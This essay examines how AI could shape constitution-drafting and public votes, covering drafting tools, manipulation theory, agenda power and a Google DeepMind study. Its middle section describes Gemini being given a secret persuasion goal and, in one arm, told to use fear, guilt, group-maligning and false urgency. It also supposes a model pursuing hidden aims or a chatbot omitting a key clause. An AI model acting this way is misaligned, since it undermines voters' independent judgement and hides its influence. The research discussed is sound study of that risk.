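# AI and collective political decisions: how AI-drafted constitutions and ideas could sway public opinion, and how to recognise manipulation

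## How AI enters the writing of constitutions and laws

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help officials write laws and sort public comments on them. Many of these systems are large language models, or models for short, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write and converse, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Their spread raises the question of how far they could influence a collective decision, meaning a choice that a whole public makes through a procedure such as an election, a referendum, a public consultation, or a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people meet to weigh an issue.

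A constitution is a country's basic law, and adopting one is among the most far-reaching collective decisions. It sets up the parliament, the government and the courts, divides power among them, lists people's rights and usually fixes how later generations may change it. Other laws must conform to it, and it is typically harder to amend than they are. *Tracking Constitutional Change* (2026), a survey by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, gives two examples. Spain's government needs a three-fifths majority in both chambers of parliament to pass its proposed amendment on abortion. In Greece, one parliament picks the articles to revise, and the next elected parliament settles the new wording. Constitutional change is common. In the first half of 2026, Kazakhstan's voters approved a new constitution that expands presidential powers, Thai voters agreed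 to start drafting one, and voters in Italy and the Maldives rejected amendments.

### The stages of making a constitution

A new constitution usually begins as a proposal from a government, a party or a popular movement. The authorities set a procedure and may consult the public. A small body, such as a commission or a ministry, writes a draft. A parliament or a special assembly debates and revises it, and in many countries voters ratify the result in a referendum. Scholars often group these steps into four phases: initiation, agenda-setting and procedural design, drafting and decision-making, and approval (Martin, 2025, *Elite Fractures, Public Capture*).

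Of 300 national constitutions that took effect between 1974 and 2021, 121 (40.3%) involved a formal public consultation, and nearly half of the consultations came after the drafters had published a text. These data, from Martin, complicate the usual description of public participation as an hourglass, wide at agenda-setting, narrow while politicians bargain over the text, and wide again at the approval vote. Martin instead compares the process to a tap that the drafters control.

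The timing of public consultation affects what people can change. Before there is a draft, they can say what the constitution should be about. Madagascar's constitutional committee took in more than 300 submissions in 2009–10, held dialogues in the country's 119 districts and then put a 138-question survey to a national conference. Once a draft exists, people mostly react to choices that someone else has made, although in some countries their reactions led to revisions. Consultation at either stage can bring in many responses. Brazil's Constituent Assembly received 72,719 handwritten postcards for the 1988 constitution. It is uncertain how much drafters use the responses they collect.

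Martin argues that elites use public consultation to build support for a project they already prefer, rather than to find out what the public wants. On this account, new leaders in democracies use it to justify a break with the past, and ruling coalitions in autocracies use it to protect a favourable division of power. Martin also cites research finding that participation can make people see a constitution as more legitimate even when it leaves the text unchanged. A large number of submissions is therefore poor evidence that the public shaped the text. Judging the public's influence requires tracing what happened to the submissions.

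### Where AI can enter

AI could play a part at each stage, and at some stages it could work for opposing sides at once.

| Stage | What people do | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Argue for a new text and set the procedure | Supply ideas and model articles; write a petition or ballot initiative |
| Consultation | Send in views, attend hearings, answer questionnaires | Sort and summarise submissions; write submissions in bulk |
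| Drafting | Turn aims and bargains into articles | Compare other constitutions; write the first draft |
| Debate | Propose amendments and argue over them | Group similar amendments; explain clauses; argue online through invented people |
| Ratification | Campaign and vote | Write campaign messages; answer voters' questions about the text |

The voters' adviser in the last row is easy to overlook. Few people read a whole constitution before voting on it, so a chatbot's summary may be the only version many of them see. An error or bias in that summary has the same effect on their votes as a change to the constitution itself.

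AI can easily produce a first draft of a constitution. *The Ethical Spirit of AI Constitutionalism* (Canopy Forum, 2025) recounts how a scholar had ChatGPT draft one for Louisiana as an exercise. This raised a problem of method, because the system keeps changing and the same request may produce a different text some months later. Anyone who wants to check how an AI draft was produced would need the exact version of the model as well as the instructions.

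In *Should AI Write Your Constitution?*, the legal scholars Richard Albert and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argue that some steps in making a constitution could prudently be left to people working with AI, or to AI alone. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, says that AI can now write a constitution for any country, but that most people's first reaction is that it should not, because a people has no greater power than to place itself under a higher law by its own consent. Albert and Frazier reply that the steps need different degrees of popular participation for the constitution to be legitimate and to be seen as legitimate. They draw on their own work advising constitution-makers and, according to Acast's *Richard Albert & Kevin Frazier on Using AI to Draft Constitutions*, on a survey of constitution writers in several countries, and they propose a set of best practices.

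Much depends on whether the steps are really separate. Sorting 72,719 postcards into themes shapes the drafters' picture of what the public wants, even if it looks like clerical work. A first draft sets the starting point for revision, and Martin found that many consultations come after the draft, so the public often meets the issue through that draft. Human staff also sort postcards and write first drafts, though, frequently in a hurry and for leaders who have a stake in the result. Delegating a step to AI is easier to defend when its output does little to constrain the next step, or when someone independent can redo it and compare the results.

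### AI in lawmaking so far

The evidence on how governments use these tools comes from ordinary laws. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In January 2026 its government launched a white paper, written with the consultancy PwC and the AI company Presight, on what it calls a regulatory intelligence ecosystem. *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, describes a live digital model of all the country's laws that would monitor changes, simulate their economic and social effects, and propose amendments. AI would assist legislators, and humans would still make the decisions at every critical point.

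In a speech in Dubai in November, the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the plan aimed to cut the time it takes to issue legislation by up to 70%. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that the government hopes to open the system next year to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists. The AI would link laws to court rulings, public services and the public's opinions, find gaps, and suggest drafts for specialists to review. This human review is the plan's safeguard, but it also adds to the time needed to issue a law.

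*Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) surveys other legislatures that have begun with narrower tasks. Italy's Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag those that may be there only to cause delay. The Italian Chamber of Deputies backs a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is expanding Ulysses, a program that classifies legislative material, and giving staff easier access to commercial models. New Zealand's law-drafting office tested AI on first drafts of explanatory notes, the clause-by-clause guides that accompany a bill, while stating concerns about over-reliance. Britain has an in-house tool called Consult that sorts responses to consultations. Little of this work is the writing of law itself, but all of it shapes what legislators read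 before they decide.

AI also writes laws, mostly out of public view. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) points out that a single legislator or assistant can use a model to draft a bill without any change in procedure. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre enacted an AI-written ordinance in 2023. The fullest record so far comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a US city of some 20,000 people. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to more than 120 local governments. Some refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, handed over all 1,974 of his ChatGPT sessions.

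On 23 December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT a set of data-centre rules that another Georgia county had been considering and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It went on to write and edit most of the final document, including the standards for water and noise, and within three months the city council passed it 3–0. Before the vote, one council member praised the work of whoever had put it together. The council had the formal power to reject or amend every line, but it voted without knowing who had drafted the document, so it was poorly placed to ask what the drafter had left out.

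Companies are also starting to sell AI tools for drafting laws. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes Vulcan Technologies, which was founded in 2025 and already has clients in American government. Its product generates proposed statutes and regulations with supporting citations.

Citizens can propose laws too, although the argument about how AI will affect this goes further than the evidence. In a ballot initiative, citizens who gather enough signatures can force a public vote. The political scientist David Altman (2026) argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that initiatives used to be rare because they required expertise, logistics and persuasion, and that AI removes all three barriers. It can draft the legal text, direct volunteers to the people most likely to sign and write a different message for each voter. In Altman's view, initiatives act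 as a safety valve for public discontent only where there is informed deliberation, a strong civil society and trust in institutions, and cheap AI campaigning weakens those conditions. One possible future is a "permanent plebiscite", with endless quick votes on AI-generated proposals. The alternative is "augmented deliberation", which would use AI to improve public reasoning, supported by labels on synthetic content, independent audits and a compulsory pause before each vote.

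Altman's central example is a hypothetical European country in 2029, where AI drafts an initiative for mass deportations and organises the signatures, and the initiative wins with 58%. Altman names no real initiative that AI drafted, but claims that the 2016 Brexit vote and Chile's 2022 constitutional plebiscite saw dynamics similar to recent AI interference. The sources cited for those two cases are only a British parliamentary report on disinformation and a podcast about uninvestigated complaints to Chile's electoral service. The real examples of rushed votes are more telling. Qatar, for example, held a constitutional referendum in November 2024 only a few weeks after its emir announced it, and 90.6% voted to end legislative elections. Altman attributes no role to AI in that vote, and the short notice was enough by itself to prevent any real debate.

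No country is known to have adopted a constitution drafted by AI, and International IDEA's survey, which covers dozens of reforms in 2026, contains no such case. This is only partly reassuring, because a country could have done so without disclosing it. Kingsland's council did not know that it was passing an AI-written law, and a national drafting committee could conceal AI's role more easily.

### Hungary's new constitution

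Hungary is starting a constitutional process of the kind at risk. On 5 December 2026, Prime Minister Péter Magyar, whose party ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power, announced the start of work on replacing the 2011 Basic Law. His government published a bill setting out the drafting process, and OBOZ.UA's *Мадяр хоче змінити конституцію Угорщини* (2026) reports that the bill is open for comment on a government online platform. In an August poll by the firm Publicus, 61% of Hungarians wanted a new constitution and 24% wanted to keep the present one.

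In a post reproduced in Actualno's *Унгария ще има нова конституция* (2026), Magyar invites comments on the bill until 15 January 2027. Fakti (2026), citing the Hungarian news site Telex, gives 12 December as the deadline for comments on the bill and 15 January for a broader questionnaire, which asks among other things whether voters should confirm the new constitution in a referendum. Officials must summarise the replies by 30 January, and parliament is due to vote on the procedure in February. A council of 40 will advise, but the government writes the text. The governing party names 10 council members, other parties name another 10, and the rest come from civil society, the legal profession and universities. The government intends to hold a referendum to confirm the constitution but has not scheduled one.

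There are no reports of AI use in any of this. The process is exposed because it gathers opinions online, leaves about two weeks to summarise them, and gives the body with the most independent members no power over the wording. Hungary also recently held a consultation that served its organiser. Orbán's government ran Voks 2025, a non-binding vote on Ukraine's accession to the European Union, within weeks, and Altman describes it as a way to manufacture a mandate for a position the government already held.

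### Two meanings of "AI constitution"

The phrase "AI constitution" can mean a country's basic law that AI helped to write. More often it now means a document in which a company sets out the values and rules that it trains its model to follow. A working group on the subject calls this second kind an AI developer's constitution in a research agenda published by Lawfare. Albert and Frazier both belong to the group, so their names appear in discussions of both kinds.

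LawAI defines such documents as ones that specify how a model should behave, override other instructions, and are trained into the model by the company. By that definition, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone ones, Anthropic's Constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Their legitimacy is in dispute. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, considers the subject too important to leave to the companies. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published in the California Law Review, objects that Anthropic places itself above everyone else who instructs its model, Claude, so that a team in San Francisco settles the values of a system used in dozens of countries.

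When a model drafts a country's constitution, the constitution a company wrote for the model has already influenced how the model handles contested questions. The country's citizens had no vote on the company's document.

### Who might steer the outcome

An outcome can favour one side without anyone having manipulated it. If someone did manipulate it, the likely place to find evidence depends on who they are.

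- A government can steer its own process, since it chooses the timing, the questions and usually the drafters. Martin's 300 cases suggest that leaders did this well before they had AI. A model that summarises the replies gives them one more place to do it.
- A party or interest group can have AI write a proposal and then campaign for it. Altman expects the gains to go to organisations with money, which are "best positioned to simulate the people".
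- A foreign state can flood a consultation. Stokel-Walker likens this to the attacks that knock a website offline by overloading it, except that here the load consists of plausible submissions and template amendments that drown out real ones.
- The model's developer can influence every text the model writes, on purpose or through its training choices. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, also warns of sudden changes to a model and of the leverage a supplier gains once a government depends on it.
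- A model might pursue aims of its own that neither its developer nor its user chose. None of the lawmaking cases above shows this. It would be hard to detect from a single draft, because a deliberate lean and an accidental one can produce the same article.
- Nobody may be steering at all. Models have default tendencies from their training, and a busy official may simply accept them. Spell had no hidden aim when he asked for an ordinance, yet ChatGPT's wording became law. If many governments rely on the same few models, small defaults could push many texts in one direction, and in constitutions that are hard to amend this could contribute to lock-in, a state in which one set of institutions becomes dominant and very hard to change.

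### An invented referendum

In this example, an imaginary country is about to vote on a new constitution, and all the figures are invented. The country expects 5 million people to vote, and polls put the draft behind by 52% to 48%, a gap of 200,000 votes if the polls are right. Earlier, the government held a consultation and received 40,000 submissions. If each came from a different voter, that is 0.8% of expected voters. One official spending three minutes on each would need 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, so the government used AI to sort them. It then had AI write the first draft of the constitution.

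The draft is losing, so anyone who wants it adopted has to win over voters before the vote. An opponent of a particular reform had an earlier, less visible chance to keep it out, when the AI sorted the submissions. If 6,000 submissions had asked for a limit on presidential terms and the AI had filed them under "other", the limit might never have reached the draft. Polls would not reveal the omission, because pollsters ask people about the text in front of them.

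## Telling manipulation from fair persuasion

Supporters of the invented draft constitution have to change many minds before the vote, which is a normal part of campaigning. Anyone who will later judge the result needs to decide in advance which methods of persuasion are fair. Otherwise they may be tempted to see manipulation only in the other side's campaign.

Rational persuasion means changing a person's mind with open aims, relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people, makes much the same distinction. It treats deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as one kind of manipulation. Coercion is different because it restricts a person's options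 by force or threat.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers disagree about the theory behind these short definitions. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion.

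The idea of bypassing reason is hard to define. Taken literally, it covers only things like hypnosis and excludes guilt trips, because the victim of a guilt trip still thinks about what to do. If it includes any influence that is not strictly rational, it covers even dressing well for a job interview.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) offers a more workable definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering another person's decision by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily find out. This definition suits online campaigning well because personal data reveal people's weak points, digital platforms adapt to each user, and people stop noticing an interface once they are used to it.

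But some manipulation is open. In the "Daisy" advertisement of the 1964 US presidential election, a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voice hints that Barry Goldwater would start a war. Its aim of winning votes for Lyndon Johnson was obvious, yet people cite it as a classic case of manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly play on guilt or temptation have usually tried to hide it and failed. That explanation fits a friend's clumsy attempt better than it fits a television advertisement.

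Trickery theories handle the advertisement more easily. On Noggle's version, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to the facts, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. Nagging and peer pressure are harder to explain this way, since they need not trick anyone. In the recent "Mistake Account", Noggle tries to cover them too by arguing that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. Whether pressure always works like that is disputed.

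Most of these theories depend on what the influencer intends, which makes them hard to apply to AI. If a campaign's software tries thousands of messages and keeps whichever ones win votes, it may settle on guilt trips that no human chose. Even without AI, a single campaign advertisement can have dozens of authors, and Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, asks whose beliefs about its arguments should decide whether it is manipulative. The encyclopedia entry describes an alternative from the philosopher Michael Klenk, who defines manipulators as people who do not care whether their method gives the target real reasons. An examiner can investigate carelessness by asking what the campaign told its software to avoid and whether anyone checked, which is much easier than proving a secret motive.

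### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues separately measure two kinds of harm from manipulation. Under their definition, every manipulation attempt involves process harm, which is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

Susser and colleagues likewise argue that the basic harm lies in the process, even when the manipulator means well and the target ends up healthier or richer. They allow that a large enough benefit could justify the manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply published in the same journal, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim.

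Outcome harm is especially hard to establish for a constitution. Voters disagree about whether a strong presidency, for example, would be good for them, and an examiner who must answer that question first is taking a side in the campaign. An examiner can assess process harm without taking a side, so it is the better test of whether a vote was fair, although the European Union's AI Act ties its ban on manipulative AI to significant harm.

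### Three hard cases

Suppose the government's chatbot always answers voters' questions about the draft constitution truthfully, but it often brings up a new right to housing and never mentions that the president's term gets longer. A test for lies would not detect a problem. Under Noggle's trickery theory, this is manipulation because the chatbot draws attention away from a clause that matters.

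Every summary leaves things out. A surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first, and the choice affects what patients do. The encyclopedia entry argues that this does not excuse manipulation, just as unavoidable bumping on a crowded train does not entitle a passenger to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

It also matters whether the speaker claims to be neutral. Readers of a party leaflet know that it gives one side and that the other side has its own. A chatbot that presents itself as a neutral guide gives its users no reason to look further. The political scientist James Fishkin, whom Noggle quotes, considers a message manipulative if it is meant to change people's views in a way they would reject after thinking about it under good conditions. Many voters would probably object if they learned about the longer term.

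The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes a stricter standard, under which persuaders appeal only to reasons that convinced them and aim to reach the truth or an agreement with the listener. This is a good standard for a citizens' assembly, but very few election campaigns would meet it. Coalition partners also often back the same constitution for different reasons.

A foreign government could secretly pay a self-described citizens' movement to publish sound arguments for a draft constitution. The arguments would be as good as if they came from anyone else. But readers also use the source to decide how closely to check a claim and what it might leave out, and they can't do that properly when the sponsor is hidden.

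Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, hold that influence is non-manipulative only if the speaker is honest about what they say, and they propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative something is. An examiner could run a similar test by comparing the effect of the unsigned article with that of the same article with its sponsor named. If the unsigned version raises average support for the draft by 4 points on a scale of 0 to 100 and the other raises it by 1 point, then at most 3 of the 4 points depended on concealment, because some of the drop may come from dislike of the foreign government. Secrecy can also have a decent motive, as when a dissident writes anonymously to avoid arrest.

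A chatbot openly labelled as the Yes campaign's might concede weak points, give sources, answer each voter's objections, and change far more minds than any leaflet. This is rational persuasion, and its success is not evidence of manipulation. The encyclopedia entry warns against suspecting manipulation just because people choose something the observer thinks unwise, since that would turn a defence of people's autonomy into an excuse for ignoring their decisions. If only one side can afford such a chatbot, there is a real complaint about the fairness of the contest, though not about the conversations.

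### Google DeepMind's experiment

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a scale of 0 to 100. A third then read cards that argued mostly for one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had been given the secret goal of winning them over to one side. In the "unsteered" group, the model was given only that goal and an instruction not to deceive or invent facts. In the "steered" group, it was also told to use specific manipulative tactics.

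Afterwards, participants rated their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The groups were fictional, as were the investment funds and food supplements in the other studies, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards favoured. These percentages come from their published counts.

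| | Cards | Unsteered model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: main investment flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: choice strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

On public policy, where the topics are closest to a referendum, both versions of the model beat the cards, with no statistically significant difference between the two versions. Petition signing rose from 34% with the cards to 39% and 40% with the two versions. Donations rose from 12% to 15%, which could be chance. The effects were largest in finance. In health, the unsteered model strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did. The health cards were focus-group reviews and worked unusually well, and Gemini's safety rules on medical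 topics may have made it repetitive.

Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit to action on policy and health, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A model that looks harmless when tested in one country could behave differently, or affect people differently, in another.

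The researchers also had a second AI model search every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group
- sowing doubt about other people and institutions, such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The steered model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the unsteered model in 8.8%, but they changed about as many minds. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or sowed doubt about other people and institutions. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made. A model might also appeal to fear because someone is already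 resisting.

How often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. An audit that finds such cues in 2% of a campaign chatbot's replies therefore provides some evidence of process harm, meaning harm from the methods used, but very little evidence of how many votes the chatbot moved. Nor is a large shift in opinion evidence of manipulation. An examiner needs the conversation logs to judge the methods, and a control group of similar people who did not talk to the chatbot to measure the effect.

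The experiment did not include an openly partisan version of the model, which would be the most important comparison for fair campaigning. Both versions hid their goal, so neither was engaged in rational persuasion as the researchers define it. The list of cues also omits hidden aims and one-sided facts, so the 8.8% does not count the kind of manipulation in the first two hard cases. Participants did not seem to notice this manipulation, so asking voters whether they felt manipulated is a poor check. When asked whether the chatbot gave a balanced and objective view of the policy, they rated the unsteered model 3.7 out of 5 on average and the steered one 3.5.

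### Can anyone draw the line?

Some philosophers think no line separates manipulation from persuasion. In his 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that cases of manipulation resemble one another but share no single defining feature. Influences vary in how much they exploit weaknesses and how open they are, so manipulation shades into persuasion. Cohen adds that much manipulation is harmless, such as calming someone's nerves to make a conversation easier. Sarah Buss makes a similar point about courtship.

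The DeepMind study gives this view some practical support. The AI that searched for cues was right on about 95% of clear examples, but it matched human raters' labels only 57% of the time on a harder set full of borderline cases. In a small test, experts and ordinary raters agreed no more than chance would predict, and experts and the AI agreed only slightly more. If trained people cannot agree on whether a sentence is manipulative, a ruling that a whole campaign was manipulative may depend mostly on who makes it. A government that lost a referendum would have an incentive to appoint raters inclined to find manipulation.

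We can distinguish manipulation from fair persuasion without a perfect definition. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the specific feature that led someone to allege manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. Examiners can then agree that a sponsor hid its name, or that a chatbot never mentioned the longer presidential term, even if they disagree about whether to call it manipulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an approximate definition is enough for law if it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. Manipulation can also be a matter of degree and still be a meaningful concept. Sunstein (2023), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, holds that the objection to manipulation grows stronger as the manipulator's motives become more selfish and as the attempt bypasses people's judgement more successfully.

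This reply works well for clear cases but less well for borderline ones. An examiner should therefore report which tactic a campaign used, how often and on how many people, and call the campaign manipulative only if the case is clear. Borderline wording in a few messages should not be enough to cast doubt on a vote.

### From one voter to a whole public

A vote can go wrong even if nobody deceives the voters. Noggle illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer refuses. The man climbs a water tower, the police conclude that he is in danger and bring him back, and the clinic admits him. He has fooled the police, which Noggle calls psychological manipulation. The officer knows what the man is doing but has no choice, and Noggle calls this situational manipulation. Redrawing electoral districts to favour one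 party goes further, because it changes who wins without changing anyone's vote.

This kind of corruption can enter a collective decision by three main routes. Fake participants can make a minority look like a majority. Someone with agenda power, the ability to choose which options go to the vote and how they are ordered and bundled, can remove the option most people want. And people's judgements may not be independent of one another.

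Independent judgment matters because it can make a majority more reliable than its individual members. Suppose 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of being right on a factual question, such as whether the draft lets the president dissolve parliament. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time, a result known as the jury theorem of the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet. If they all adopt the answer of the same chatbot, and it is right 55% of the time, the majority will also be right only 55% of the time. Real voters fall somewhere in between, since they talk to each other and read the same news, and for much of a constitution there is no correct answer. But a shared source can make a public look far more certain than its members' own thinking would justify.

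Democratic theory offers conditions for spotting such failures. *Elections Without Democracy* (Schedler, 2002), a study of authoritarian governments that hold elections, builds on the work of the political theorist Robert Dahl to list seven things a democratic election needs. The vote must confer real power. Citizens must be free to put forward alternatives and to learn about them. All adults must be able to take part and to vote without threats or bribes. Officials must count the votes honestly and equally, and the winners must be able to take office and serve out their terms.

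Schedler's list was made for elections that come round again, in which voters can correct a mistake a few years later. A constitution may last for generations, so it also matters whether opponents can challenge the process before the result becomes binding. Four conditions cover most of what AI could affect:

| Condition | Question to ask | A failure involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal say | Did every eligible person count once, and nobody else at all? | Invented citizens send thousands of submissions |
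| Independent judgement | Could people learn from several sources and make up their own minds, without manipulation? | Most voters rely on one chatbot that leaves out a clause |
| Open agenda | Could people outside the drafting body propose an option and find out what happened to it? | Sorting software loses a popular demand |
| Chance to contest | Could opponents see how the text was made, reply in time and get errors corrected? | Nobody kept the instructions given to the model |

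Schedler compares a gross violation of one condition to multiplying by zero, because it makes the election undemocratic however well it meets the rest. An average score would hide such a violation. Schedler also accepts that no country meets the conditions perfectly, so the size of each failure matters. For example, 15,000 fake submissions among 40,000 are a much more serious failure than five.

Suppose that in the invented referendum the AI did file the 6,000 requests for a presidential term limit, 15% of all submissions, under "other". Everyone who wrote in was real and nobody lied to them, but the agenda was not open, because voters can only choose between the draft without the limit and the existing constitution. A fair campaign and an accurate count would not change that. Whether it can still be put right depends on the chance to contest it. If the government publishes the submissions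 and how the AI sorted them, opponents can find the requests and press for the limit before the vote. If it publishes only a summary, they may never learn that the requests existed.

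## Testing a draft for the drafter's slant

The loss of the term limit in the invented referendum is an example of agenda power. Agenda power can decide an outcome without changing anyone's mind, so an examiner who looks only at the campaign will miss it.

### How a drafter can win without persuading anyone

Suppose voters compare three rival drafts, A, B and C, two at a time. One third of the voters rank them A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. The first and last groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and last prefer C to A. Every draft loses to one of the others by two to one, so the order of voting decides which one wins.

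| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, calls this pattern a Condorcet cycle. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the cycle arises because a different majority forms in each contest. Many decisions contain no cycle. If one draft would beat every rival head-to-head, it wins whatever the order of the votes, so an organiser who wants to stop it has to keep it off the ballot.

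Voters who look ahead can upset the organiser's plan. Suppose B meets C first and the winner meets A. Voters can see that B would lose to A, whereas C would beat A. Their first vote is therefore a choice between A and C as the final result, and two thirds prefer C. But an organiser who wants A and expects this can hold back B instead, so that A meets C first, and the same reasoning then leads the voters to A.

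*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result for a legislature in which one person makes every proposal and can adapt each one to the last vote. Even if the legislators look ahead, the proposer ends up with their favourite policy, provided there are enough rounds and, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer. In the standard model of voting on policy, that last condition is almost certain to hold once a decision has three or more separate dimensions, and a constitution has dozens. The proposer can therefore gain power by adding issues to the package, even settled ones. A fixed deadline also helps the proposer, because earlier studies found that open-ended negotiation severely limits their power.

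*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club's vote on which aircraft to own. It concludes that controlling the agenda can sometimes be enough on its own to control a group's decision, though nobody yet knew how wide the range of such cases was.

These results apply to an assembly that votes many times on a changing text. A referendum usually offers one vote on one text, and *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses that case. In a simplified version, the strength of a country's presidency lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and people vote for whichever option is closer to the strength they want. The middle voter, with half the electorate on either side, wants 0.5. The existing constitution is at 0.1, and the drafters want the strongest president they can get.

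A draft at 0.8 is 0.3 away from the middle voter's preferred 0.5, while the existing constitution is 0.4 away. The middle voter therefore accepts the draft, as does everyone who wants a stronger presidency than the middle voter does. Any draft up to 0.9 passes for the same reason. At exactly 0.9 the middle voter is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes. If a rival could propose a competing draft, both sides would have reason to move towards 0.5, but voters offered a single draft can only accept it or keep the existing constitution.

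The worse the existing rule, the more the drafters can get. If it were at 0.3, they could go no higher than 0.7, and if it were at 0.5, they could gain nothing. A change to Oregon's school budget rules tested this. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back to very low spending or none at all. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this change sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with a bad fallback.

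In the model, everyone votes and the drafters know exactly what voters want. Real drafters have to guess and may ask for too much. In the invented referendum, the draft trails by 52% to 48%. If voters' wishes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the presidency is the only issue, the draft must be at 0.94, which puts the dividing line between yes and no at 0.52, halfway between 0.1 and 0.94. Lowering the draft to 0.88 would move the line to 0.49 and win 51% of the vote, but the presidency would still be much stronger than the middle voter wants.

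Voters reject only drafts beyond 0.9. Within the range that can pass, the draft's position depends on the drafter. If one model tends to write 0.7 where another would write 0.5, voters would approve either draft, so the choice of model would determine which position became constitutional law.

Bundling changes into one draft adds to this power. Suppose one third of voters oppose both a longer presidential term and a weaker constitutional court. Another third want the weaker court but not the longer term, and care more about the court. The last third want the longer term but not the weaker court, and care more about the term. In separate votes, each change loses by two to one. A draft with both changes wins by two to one, because the second and third groups each get the change they care about most. Miller calls such an alliance a coalition of minorities.

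Governments have used bundles for decades without AI. In 2010, Turkey's government put 26 constitutional amendments into one yes-or-no question, although opposition parties and civil society groups repeatedly asked for separate votes. The package passed with 58% of the vote. Houston argues in *Twenty-Six Amendments, but Only One Vote* that its changes to the judiciary opened the way to the later presidential system. Russia's 2020 vote combined more than 200 proposals, including inflation-proof pensions and a change that lets Vladimir Putin stay in power until 2036. Houston recommends that each constitutional question cover a single subject. Such a rule might not have saved Turkish democracy, since a determined government has other methods, but it would have shown which amendments had majority support.

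The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, also opposes questions that join unrelated provisions. But its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) makes an exception for the total revision of a constitution. The rule therefore does not protect voters when the proposal is a completely new constitution, which combines more provisions than any other proposal.

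### Whether models have slants of their own

The most direct evidence comes from *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), which reports on 40 simulated constitutional assemblies run with models from six product lines. In each session, one model played every part: five debaters with fixed outlooks (such as a libertarian and a pragmatist), a neutral secretary who wrote the text and, in half the sessions, an authoritarian opponent. The debaters proposed and argued about articles, then voted on the secretary's draft. The researchers divided the 40 drafts into 627 clauses and sorted these into 11 themes.

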